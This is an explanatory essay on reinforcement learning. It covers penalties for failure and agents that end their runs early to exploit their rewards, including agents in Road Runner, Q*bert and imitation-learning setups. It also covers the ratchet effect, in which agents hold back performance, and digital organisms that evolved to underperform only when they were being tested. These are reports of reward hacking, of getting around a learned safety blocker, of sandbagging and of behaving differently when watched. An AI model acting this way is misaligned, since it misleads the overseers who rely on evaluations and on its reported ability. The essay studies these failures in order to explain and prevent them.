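Ending a run early is a known technique for handling safety constraints. *MOPA* (2022) takes a task with such constraints and defines a second version that terminates early but has the same optimal values. The optimal values can match only if the objective scores an early end below safe continuation. If each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and ending carried none, stopping the run at the first violation would give the controller a reason to commit one.

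### What the theorem assumes

Massiani and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that failure comes within a fixed time once it is certain. The last assumption is restrictive. Suppose a weak motor is holding up a heavy arm. Just past the angle at which the motor can no longer lift it, the arm sinks very slowly, and it takes longer to fall the closer it starts to that angle. No single time limit therefore covers every state from which failure is certain. In continuous time, the assumption requires a sudden change in the dynamics, such as the edge of a shelf. Massiani and colleagues reply that smooth models often predict far longer delays before failure than occur in real machines, so a model with a bounded delay can be more accurate near the point where failure becomes certain.

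They expect the result to extend to noisy systems if the designer replaces the viability kernel with the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure regardless of the noise. The grid in the opening section is one such system. The agent often slips sideways, but every square has at least one move, sometimes into a wall, that carries no risk of the pit. With a reward of −1 for the pit, the optimal policy avoided all risk only when the penalty per step was below 0.0221.

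That is enough to work out a safe penalty for the original step cost of 0.04. There is no discounting and every run ends at the exit or in the pit, so the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the step cost to the difference in value between the two. At a step cost of 0.0221, that difference was 2. At 0.04 it has to be about 3.6, so the pit must be worth less than about −2.6.

If noise can push the system into failure from every state, no controller is safe in this sense. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure would then make the controller worse at its task.

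### Which rewards raise the threshold

A tiny penalty is sometimes enough. In another of their examples, a simplified satellite has to hold a height of 10 by firing a thruster towards or away from the planet. It crashes if its height drops to 1 and loses radio contact if it reaches 15, and both count as failure. The discount factor is 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for being at height 10 with no vertical speed, any penalty above 0 produces a safe controller, because the satellite can reach that state from anywhere in the viability kernel.

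Designers seldom use such a sparse reward, since an agent may search for a long time before it finds one. If they instead give a reward of 1 whenever the height is within 1 of the target, whatever the speed, a satellite that passes through that band on its way to failure collects rewards that a safe one may not. With this reward, Massiani and colleagues found that the penalty had to rise to 111 before the controller was safe everywhere. When they instead subtracted 1 for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster, the penalty had to rise to 136.

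Discounting explains much of the gap between rewards of 1 and penalties above 100. At γ = 0.6, a penalty seven steps away counts for less than 3% of its size. The speed penalty is similar to the per-step penalty in minimum-time control, because both penalise the controller for being in safe states. A designer can avoid raising the threshold by adding positive rewards only inside the viability kernel and negative rewards only outside it, though this may change which safe policy is best.

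### A chain of four states

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) look for a penalty that would work for any task in a given environment, so that a designer would not have to adjust it each time the task changes. They call the smallest such penalty the Minmax penalty.

A chain of four states illustrates the problem. Without noise, the crash is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away, and each step costs 1. Crashing therefore costs 1 and reaching the goal costs 2, so the agent crashes. If the designer replaces the cost of the crashing step with a penalty, the agent heads for the goal instead once the penalty exceeds 2.

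Their estimate of the penalty uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that a run can last under a policy that is certain to finish. The controllability C is the smallest difference, other than zero, that a change of policy can make to the probability of a crash. If the task's rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the penalty is

(R_max − R_min) · D / C

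In the chain, R_min is −1, D is 2, and R_max is 0 if it includes the reward after the run ends. Changing the policy turns a certain crash into a certain success, so C is 1. The formula gives 2, which is exactly where the agent switches.

Dividing by C raises the required penalty when the agent has little control over whether it fails. Suppose one policy reduces the probability of a crash by only 0.01 but takes two extra steps, each of which lowers the agent's score by 1. The agent will accept the delay only if 0.01 times the penalty exceeds 2, so the penalty must be above 200, as the formula gives for D = 2 and C = 0.01.

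According to an early form of the theorem, whatever the task's rewards, a penalty above this number would make every optimal policy as safe as possible, and a smaller one would make every optimal policy unsafe. The second claim is false, and the chain provides a counterexample. Suppose each step towards the goal has a reward of −0.25 instead of −1, and the penalty for crashing is 1. The rewards still lie between −1 and 0, so the formula still gives 2, which is twice the penalty. But the total reward for reaching the goal is now −0.5, compared with −1 for crashing, so the optimal policy goes to the goal. The formula gives the penalty needed for the worst case within the given range of rewards, and easier tasks need less.

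Nangue Tasse and colleagues drop the second claim in the 2024 version. They give lower and upper bounds for the Minmax penalty, and add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do so in a reasonable time for every large environment. Their practical algorithm estimates the lower bound from the values the agent learns as it goes along.

The newest version, which Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, is simpler still. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe step. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. They report that agents trained this way learned safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks. These experiments are good evidence that the rule works in practice,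 but they don't prove that the penalty will be large enough in every environment.

### Why not make the penalty enormous?

The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* supports setting a very large penalty, such as a million, without working out the threshold, if the agent can calculate its optimal policy exactly. Penalties that large cause problems for agents that have to learn their policies.

Very large penalties can cause numerical errors. Many learning systems store numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near one million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.0625 apart, so it can't represent a change of 0.1 accurately. Near ten million they are 1 apart, and a deduction of 0.1 per step is lost to rounding. A system that adds a penalty this large to ordinary rewards can lose the differences that distinguish a good safe plan from a poor one. Massiani and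 colleagues note that very large penalties can make a problem ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the calculation cause large errors in the result. They recommend the smallest penalty that stops the controller choosing failure.

Large penalties can also slow learning. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents on the four-state chain, small penalties could lead to crashes, while large ones could lengthen training. Exploration is one likely reason. Suppose an agent beside a cliff occasionally tries a random action, which gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step. With a penalty of 5, it loses an average of 0.05 per step. With a penalty of 10,000, it loses an average of 100 per step, and many learning methods will include that loss in their estimate of the cliff path's value, even if the path would be perfectly safe once the agent stopped exploring. The agent may then avoid a goal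 it needs to reach.

Large penalties can also make a fully trained controller useless when the task involves a little unavoidable risk. In the earlier example, the goal is 50 steps away and costs 3.95 to reach. Suppose the first step towards it carries a 1% chance of a crash. The trip then costs about 3.91 plus a hundredth of the penalty, while wandering safely forever costs 10, so the controller wanders once the penalty exceeds about 609. A penalty between 10 and about 609 stops it from crashing on purpose but still lets it head for the goal.

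The theorem applies even less well to neural networks. Its proof assumes that values inside and outside the viability kernel can be lowered independently. A network estimates both with the same parameters, so a heavy penalty on doomed states can also lower its estimates for safe states nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case, but they cite a benchmark in which agents trained with simple penalties satisfied their safety constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems. Penalties therefore often work in practice without the theorem's guarantee.

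### When the designer accepts some risk

Many designers would accept a small probability of failure in return for better performance. A penalty is poorly suited to this trade-off because it tends to push the controller to one extreme or the other.

Massiani and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.1. An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 and leads straight to failure. The designer allows a discounted risk of at most 0.01, so the best permitted policy takes the fatal action with probability 0.1. If the agent takes it with probability θ and failure costs p, its expected total is

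0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1p)

No penalty makes the designer's intended policy, θ = 0.1, the only optimal one. The agent does best by always taking the fatal action when p is below 10 and by never taking it when p is above 10. At exactly 10, every θ gives a total of 0, so 0.1 does no better than certain destruction.

Constrained methods instead specify the acceptable risk directly, by setting a limit on a separate safety cost. The result depends on that limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that earlier work usually set it high, for example at 25, so training put little pressure on the agents to make failure as rare as possible.

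In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) require the agent to reach its goal and avoid failure with at least a given probability, and to minimise its expected costs subject to that. Their method computes certificates that identify the states from which the requirement can still be met, much as the viability kernel identifies the states from which failure can still be avoided. Crashing early may still save costs, but the agent can use that saving only within the risk the designer has allowed. The designer still has to decide what the agent should do in states from which no policy meets the requirement.

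## Which trained agents have ended their own runs, and why?

Some trained agents have ended their own runs to escape an ongoing penalty or to restart and collect the same points again. Others have done so because their learning method assigned a misleading value to ending the run. Most of these cases come from video games and simulated robots, where a "death" has few consequences for the designers.

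In each case, the agent may have found the best plan under its reward, or it may have learned badly. One way to tell is to ask whether a perfect optimiser with the same reward in the same environment would also end its run. If so, the ending is optimal, and better training won't prevent it. Otherwise, the ending is a learning error.

### Escaping a running penalty

In *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life*, Perez describes a student project in which the agent gained points for eating pellets and ghosts, and lost points when a ghost caught it. It also lost points for living too long, because the students wanted it to finish levels quickly. In their first test, Pac-Man sat still until a ghost appeared and then ran straight at it.

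Perez blames the balance of the rewards but doesn't give their values or describe a corrected version. The students had planned to adjust the values until the agent behaved as they wanted.

Suppose a player loses 1 point per step and 50 for being caught, and earns 300 for eating all the pellets in a level. A skilled player who clears the level in 200 steps finishes with 100 points. A beginner might earn 20 points from pellets and survive for 100 steps before being caught, finishing with −130. Running into a ghost after five steps would give −55. The beginner therefore does better by dying early, although a perfect optimiser would clear the level. The agent's behaviour appeared at the start of training, so this kind of learning error is a plausible explanation.

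An untrained Pac-Man program can also end its own run. *Project 3*, a programming exercise for students at James Madison University, includes a planner that looks a few moves ahead and assumes the ghosts will always make the worst move for Pac-Man. On a board where Pac-Man looks trapped, the planner sends him at the closest ghost because there is a constant penalty for staying alive.

The penalty for dying is hundreds of times the penalty for making a move. On another board in the exercise, the planner values its position at 9, 8 and 7 when it searches one, two and three moves ahead, but at −492 when it searches four moves ahead and finds that it will die. The penalty doesn't stop a planner from dying early if it predicts death whatever it does, because waiting only adds more move penalties.

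The worst-case planner's choice would be optimal if the ghosts played perfectly, but its model of them is wrong, because in the exercise they move at random. It always loses on the trapped board, while a planner that averages over the ghosts' possible moves wins about half its games there.

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) measured the effect of a running penalty on an agent that had to balance a double pendulum. The agent normally receives a reward of up to 10 per step, but Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive. The learning algorithm gave the state after a fall a value of 0, as is usual.

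With the original rewards, twelve trained agents averaged 5,501. After the subtraction, the average was 35.6 on the original scale, about as much as an agent can earn in four steps. With a second learning algorithm, the average fell from 8,662 to 35.5. The agents had learned to let the pendulum fall almost at once.

The same thing happened with a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar. Its task was to swing as widely as possible, and its reward was always negative, but closer to 0 for better swings. If any motor drew more than 1 ampere, the run ended as a failure. When the value after failure was set to 0, the robot learned to reach the cut-off as fast as it could.

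Kobayashi treats this as a fault in the learning algorithm, arguing that subtracting a constant from the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. But here the subtraction stopped when the run ended, so an immediate fall was optimal for the objective as implemented. The agents also found this policy very reliably, with a standard deviation across the twelve of 0.1, compared with about 4,000 under the original rewards.

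Kobayashi's correction estimates the final state's value as if the run had continued, then subtracts an amount that is never negative. Ending therefore counts as worse than an ordinary step to the same state. The subtraction shrinks when the system is nearly at rest, so an agent that has reached its target isn't driven to keep exploring. With this correction, the two algorithms scored 6,020 and 8,132 on the pendulum with negative rewards, and the robot learned to swing without drawing too much current.

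Ignoring endings was less reliable. An agent that kept estimating future value past the fall scored 6,443 with one algorithm and 61 with the other. Under this rule, the robot kept triggering the cut-off because its reward did not depend on electrical current.

### Restarting to collect the same points

In the game *Road Runner*, the player scores points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the Coyote that chases it. Agents trained to maximise the score learn to let the Coyote kill them on Level 1. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that dying at a precise moment makes the game repeat part of Level 1, where the agent earns more than it would on Level 2.

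The agent gains by dying because it can replay Level 1 and avoid Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Suppose the replayed stretch is worth 1,000 points, the agent can currently score 300 on Level 2, and an expert could score 3,000. At its present skill, the agent does better by dying. That would still be true if it improved to 500 on Level 2, so small improvements give it no incentive to stop dying.

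Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. They say a human player would never get stuck in it. On that view, dying is a learning error, although it earns the agent more points than playing on badly would.

The researchers tried to correct this by blocking fatal moves. A person did the blocking for the first 4.5 hours, and then a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote. The classifier didn't block this, presumably because the position differed from its training examples. The researchers corrected mistakes in the training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without blocking, the rate was 0.005.

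They also tried a penalty for dying on Level 1 that was larger than anything the agent could earn in a run, so dying there could not be optimal. Agents still sometimes got stuck with a policy that killed them quickly and incurred the penalty, which is clearly a learning error.

A similar case comes from *Q\*bert*, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to maximise the game score by making random changes to a policy and combining the versions that scored best. One agent stopped trying to complete the level and repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. The agent lost a life each time, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life.

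*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) instead attributes the same behaviour to a bug that stops the game counting the fall as a lost life. Under either explanation, the agent could repeat the trick until the run reached its maximum length. The researchers had let runs continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending the run at the first death would have removed the incentive, but also ruled out those strategies.

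The trick may be another local optimum rather than the best policy available. After five hours of training, three runs of the method averaged about 5,100, 16,700 and 263,000 points on *Q\*bert*, so at most one of them can have found the best policy.

Suppose an agent's points add up across restarts, a game over carries no penalty, and a reward of 100 points lies fifty steps from the start. An agent that restarts as soon as it has the reward earns 2 points per step. Without discounting, playing on is better only if the rest of the game yields more than 2 points per step. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) warns of this endless cycle if a learning algorithm adds up game points across restarts, but does not report an agent that did it. Its agents count game points only up to the game over, while a separate bonus for exploring continues beyond it.

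### When a classifier supplies the reward

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a reward written for the task. A classifier estimates the probability D that an action in a particular situation came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives more reward when D is higher, while the classifier keeps training to tell the two apart. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier can only guess, and D is 0.5. The best-known such method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

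Designers can turn D into a reward in several ways:

| D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give the more expert-like action the higher reward. But log D is always negative, so the agent loses reward at every step, however well it imitates the expert. Because −log(1 − D) is always positive, even an agent that imitates badly gains reward at every step. The reward after the run ends is normally 0.

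Suppose the expert takes ten steps to reach a goal, and the agent can jump into a pit on its first step. With a reward of log D and no discounting, perfect imitation gives a total of −6.9. If the classifier gives the jump a D of 0.01, jumping gives −4.6, so the agent jumps. To deter the jump, its D would have to be below 1 in 1,024. If the expert's run never ends and γ is 0.99, perfect imitation gives −69, and D would have to be below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. An ideal classifier would give a D of exactly 0 to an action the expert never takes, making the penalty infinite, but a trained network usually gives a small positive number.

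*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the opposite bias in a chain of three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent goes to the second state, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's route. A fully trained classifier gives a D of 1/2 to the step from the first state to the second, 0 to the step back, and 2/3 to the step into the goal. With a reward of −log(1 − D), these steps are worth 0.69, 0 and 1.10. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 1.78 and the agent's is worth 2.44, so the agent gains by going back.

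*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extends this to routes of any length. It assumes a classifier that gives a fixed positive reward for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent that follows the expert almost to the goal and then loops earns at least as much as the expert if γ is 0.618 or more, and designers usually set γ much closer to 1.

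These biases can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling. They used the reward −log(1 − D) but fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received a constant 0.69 per step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward with a trained classifier failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

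### Tests on small grids

Jena and colleagues compared the formulas on five grid tasks. In the first two, the run can end early only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure, when the agent opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order, or touches lava. They trained three agents with each reward and recorded twenty runs per agent, with these success rates:

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
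|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned value for endings | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the always-positive reward stayed in the grid until time ran out. A constant negative reward was enough to teach an agent to cross an empty room, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. With four doors, an agent with that reward went to the nearest one. Jena and colleagues write that this was the red door 25% of the time, as expected by chance, but their table lists 38%.

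The log D reward did much better with a trained classifier, so the classifier's information about the expert outweighed most of the bias. The agent still failed in 7% to 17% of runs on the three tasks where it could end the run in the wrong way.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests that isolate the bias, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Each has three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states or enter the third, which ends the run. Every step gives +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. An agent that leaves at the first opportunity collects two rewards, one that never leaves collects ten, and one that chooses randomly collects about 3.9 on average. The best policy is therefore to stay in EarlyTerm+ and leave immediately in EarlyTerm−.

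Three publicly available implementations of GAIL were trained on demonstrations of the best policy, with fifteen repetitions each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random choices on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Implementations of the same method can therefore have opposite biases, and each may seem to imitate well on a task that suits its bias.

Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns its reward function from comparisons between equally long clips, which, as explained earlier, can't reveal a constant in the reward. Here the constant was the only thing to learn, so the program kept its random initial reward function. That function determined whether the agent lingered or left, and the results varied between expert and random performance.

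In most of these imitation cases, ending the run or refusing to end it can be optimal under the agent's reward. Longer training would not correct this, because the fault is in how the reward represents the expert's behaviour.

### Learning a value for endings

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the classifier score endings too. When a run ends, the agent enters an extra state that it never leaves, and the classifier learns how typical this state is of the expert's runs compared with the agent's. If the reward in that state is r at each step, ending adds γr / (1 − γ) to the agent's total. The agent can then learn to seek endings when its expert finishes quickly and to avoid them when its expert never falls. With this change, the robot arm learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

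The remedy amplifies small differences in the classifier's output, D. At γ = 0.99, ending the run adds 99 times r, the reward for the extra state. If that reward is log D − log(1 − D), ending is worth about +40 when D for the extra state is 0.6 and about −40 when it is 0.4.

It also gives every kind of ending the same value. If the expert always finishes at a goal, the extra state looks expert-like, and the agent gets the same bonus for touching lava as for reaching the goal. Jena and colleagues found that agents trained this way opened the red door in only 26% of runs, about as often as if they had picked doors at random. The researchers used their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm, so the result may not carry over exactly to the original.

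They recommend using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, without the extra state. Expert-like actions then earn positive rewards and others earn negative ones. They argue that, with a classifier that gives R for each expert action and −R for any other, an agent earns less by looping or ending early than by copying the expert. This formula had the highest success rates in their tests, but on the three harder tasks it beat log D by two to seven runs out of sixty.

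Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised using that formula with a reward of 0 after the run ends. At the start of training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so nearly every step has a negative reward. Agents then often learn to end the run early instead of imitating the expert. Jena and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this stage, because it is about an agent that can already follow the expert for most of the route.

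The two groups also studied different kinds of task. The expert ends its run in all five grid tasks, so an agent that rushes to end its own may still succeed, but Hopper's expert keeps going. Under this formula, even a perfect imitator of Hopper's expert would have a D of 0.5 and a reward of 0 per step, so it would get no more reward from hopping than from having stopped.

### Agents that avoid dying because the start is familiar

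Curiosity gave some agents a reason to stay alive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulated environments without using game scores. An agent's reward was the error in its own predictions of what would happen next, so it received more reward where events were less predictable.

The researchers also removed the signal that tells a learning algorithm when a run has ended, so dying only returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. In *Breakout*, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated during play. Running out of lives restores the original wall, so the agent tried to keep playing.

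Suppose the familiar opening lasts 100 steps and earns 0.1 per step, while the part of the game the agent has just reached earns 1 per step. Without discounting, dying and replaying the opening reduces the agent's total reward by about 90. Avoiding death is therefore optimal, even though the agent's objective includes no reward for survival.

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal too much about how to play. In *Breakout*, an agent that receives +1 for every step alive and 0 for death can reach a high score without any curiosity. A curious agent is rewarded for its prediction errors, which were never negative as they measured them, so counting death as 0 would also have given it an incentive to survive just to collect more reward. Removing the signal let them separate the effect of curiosity from the effect of survival.

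*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* gives a related example of a human player called Alice. If her future reward dropped to exactly 0 at a game over, she might become too cautious. In fact she loses only the time spent replaying the opening, which is presumably less interesting to her by then.

A curiosity-driven agent can become less averse to dying once it predicts the later stages of a game as well as the opening, because dying then loses it little reward. If the game restarts somewhere less familiar, dying could even become its best move.

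### Whether the problem remains

Current training methods have not removed the incentive. In 2023, Kobayashi found that widely used software libraries generally assigned a value of 0 to the state after a run ended, although newer ones had begun to treat time limits separately. A value of 0 was still standard for true terminal states in 2026, according to the paper on stochastic decision horizons mentioned in the opening section. If a designer makes every reward negative and adds no failure penalty, failing immediately is therefore still the best plan, and a better learning algorithm would find it sooner.

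Better training should make learning errors like the Road Runner case rarer, because an agent that masters Level 2 quickly has less reason to keep replaying Level 1. For cases where ending the run is optimal, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues proposed automatic penalties in 2026. These increase the penalty for failure as the agent learns how much reward it can get, but the designer must first know which endings count as failures.

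The tests of particular GAIL programs date from 2020, and later versions may behave differently. Designers can check a program with the two EarlyTerm tests. Freire and colleagues trained each agent for only 500,000 steps on these tests. A program that does well on one and badly on the other is biased towards ending runs or prolonging them.

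## When does it pay an agent to perform below its ability?

An agent gains by performing below its ability when the reward it gives up now is smaller than the discounted value of what it would lose later by doing well. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a Soviet factory that met its target got a higher one in later years, which gave its manager less reason to push for output. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after a toothed wheel that turns only one way.

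Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He models a firm that, over many periods, weighs higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later.

### When good results raise the quota

Two periods are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose full effort pays a worker 10 now, but the employer responds by raising the quota, so the worker gets only 2 later. Holding back pays 6 now and 8 later, because the quota stays where it is. The totals are

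full effort: 10 + 2γ

holding back: 6 + 8γ

Holding back gives up 4 now to gain 6 later, so it is better when 6γ > 4, which means γ above two thirds. Holding back gives 13.2 against 11.8 for full effort at γ = 0.9, and 10 against 11 at γ = 0.5. If the worker would lose 6 in every later period instead of one, holding back would be better at any γ above 0.4. A worker about to leave the job does better with full effort in either case.

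Targets often move gradually. Suppose a factory earns 1 for each unit above its target, and every year the planner moves the target halfway towards the latest output. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. At γ = 0.9, these increases reduce the factory's later bonuses by a discounted total of 0.82, so the extra unit is worth only 0.18. The manager will not produce it if the effort costs more than that, even though the immediate bonus is 1.

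### Hiding ability from a planner

The planner in that example follows a fixed rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, think it more realistic that planners change the terms whenever they learn something useful. In their model a firm is either strong or weak, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays a bonus for each unit of output and adds or subtracts a lump sum. After seeing what the firm produces in the first period, the planner sets new terms for the second.

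A planner that knows the firm's strength will set the lump sum so that the firm just breaks even. If the planner is unsure, it has to choose terms on which a weak firm breaks even, which give a strong firm a profit. The strong firm loses this profit if it reveals its strength.

Some numbers show how the firm decides. Let producing y units cost a weak firm y²/2 and a strong firm y²/4, and let the bonus in the first period be 1 per unit. The most profitable output is then 1 unit for a weak firm and 2 for a strong one. Leaving the lump sum aside, a strong firm earns 2 − 1 = 1 if it produces 2 units and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if it imitates a weak firm. Hiding therefore costs it 0.25. Its profit in the second period depends on what the planner then believes:

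| Planner's belief about the firm | Strong firm's later profit |
|---|---|
| certainly strong | 0 |
| equally likely to be strong or weak | 0.37 |
| certainly weak | 0.50 |

(Here an extra unit of output is worth 2 to society, and each unit of money that the planner pays out has a social cost of 1.)

If the planner started with even odds, a strong firm always hides when γ is above 0.68, because 0.37γ is then more than the 0.25 it gives up. When γ is below 0.5, a strong firm produces 2 units, because it would gain less than 0.25 even if it convinced the planner that it was weak. Freixas and colleagues show that between these values, a strong firm randomises between hiding and producing 2 units. If strong firms always hid, the planner would learn nothing from low output, and a strong firm would lose more by hiding than it gained. If they never hid, the planner would take low output as proof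 of weakness, and a strong firm would gain by hiding.

The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first bonus. At a bonus of 1.5, hiding costs the strong firm 0.56, more than it could ever recover. But a high bonus also costs society more. Freixas and colleagues find that when the future counts for little, the planner should offer the bonus that would be best for a single period. If hiding costs more as the bonus rises, as it does here, the best first bonus is never lower than this single-period bonus. When the two kinds of firm are nearly alike and the future matters a lot, the planner may do better to let the strong one hide.

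Similar firms are hard to tell apart because imitating a slightly weaker firm costs so little. If the strong firm were only 10% more productive than the weak one, hiding its ability at a bonus of 1 would cost it about 0.005 and could gain it up to 0.05. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) proves a stronger result in a related model, where no first-period scheme fully separates agents by ability.

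This depends on the planner being free to change its terms after seeing what the firm produces. If it could commit to the same terms for both periods, a strong firm would lose nothing by producing 2 units each time.

### Output restriction in a machine shop

The sociologist Donald Roy worked as an operator in a machine shop and saw workers there make this calculation, which he described in 1952. The figures below come from Roger Martin's summary, as quoted in the 2012 blog post *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*.

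The shop's timing department gave each job points according to its difficulty. An operator earned one cent per point, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Workers' hourly totals fell between 115 and 134 points in 47% of all hours and between 35 and 54 in another 24%, with few hours in any other range. The totals should have been spread over a wide range if workers had simply produced what they could.

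The higher cluster came from easy jobs, which the workers called "gravy". If anyone turned in more than about 134 points an hour, the timing department would cut the job's point value, often drastically. Workers therefore slowed down or loafed for hours to stay under that figure. When Roy reached 150 points on a gravy job, angry colleagues confronted him.

An operator who speeds up from 134 to 150 points an hour earns another 16 cents in the first hour. If the timing department then cuts the job's value by 20%, the same fast pace brings in only 120 points an hour, which is 14 cents less than he earned when he held back. After two hours at the new rate, he has lost more than he gained.

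The colleagues' anger suggests that one operator's fast work could cost them money too. An operator who planned to leave the following week might have earned more by working fast for a few hours, but everyone else who did that job would have faced the lower rate. Pressure from colleagues made holding back worthwhile even for workers who had little stake in future rates.

The hours between 35 and 54 points came from "stinkers", jobs so hard for their point value that operators gave up on earning more than the guaranteed minimum. Further effort brought no money, since 54 points paid the same as 84, but an operator who fell below this range risked dismissal for incompetence. Unlike the operators on gravy jobs, who were sandbagging to avoid the consequences of a good result, these workers were only avoiding unrewarded effort.

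Roy estimated that the two together kept the shop at about half of its potential output. That figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from the ratchet effect alone. The cluster just below 134 points is better evidence for the ratchet effect, since a general dislike of work would not explain why so many workers stopped there.

The blog's author suggests that managers could promise never to lower a job's value. But managers don't know the right value to begin with, and to find it they would have to time the workers, who have an incentive to look slow while being timed.

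### Experiments and surveys

It is hard to tell on a shop floor whether workers hold back because of the pay rules or because of local custom, so Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) built the incentive into a laboratory experiment in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*. They modelled employment as a relationship over several periods in which the firm can't observe the worker's ability. They found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and competition nearly eliminated them.

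Competition could help, partly because a worker who has shown high ability can take it elsewhere. In the earlier example, a worwho gave full effort received a payoff of only 2 afterwards. If a rival employer offers the worker x instead, full effort gives 10 + γx, and holding back is better only if γ(8 − x) is greater than 4. An outside offer of 4 or more therefore removes the incentive to hold back at every discount factor, even though the original employer still raises its quota.

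*The Ratchet Effect* (2024), however, rejects the ratchet hypothesis for senior managers. It argues that tests in earlier research could find a ratchet effect where there was none, and instead uses nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, to examine whether managers regard their next target as harder after a good year. They tended to regard it as easier, especially where they knew more than their superiors about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible.

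A target can rise and still become easier to meet. Suppose a manager sells 110 units against a target of 100, and next year's target is 105. If the good year reflects a lasting improvement and she now expects to sell 118, the new target is easier for her than the old one was. She would have nothing to gain by selling less. An agent has a reason to hold back only if a good result would leave it worse off later than a mediocre one, and we can't infer that from a higher target alone.

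### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

The same behaviour can arise in systems that don't anticipate anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. An organism that performs certain tasks runs faster and so copies itself sooner.

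Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of ever-faster copying. He set the system to pause at each mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have stopped copying rates from improving, but after holding steady for a while, they began to rise.

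*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* traces this to the test's inputs, which were always the same. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The system recorded no improvement and let them through, and they copied themselves quickly once they were back among the others.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. That helped, but copying rates still improved, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of surviving the test. If its line then grew 1.5 times as fast per generation as its parent's, its expected size after two generations would be 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125 times that of the parent's line, so the faster growth would already outweigh the risk of failing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem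 by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors.

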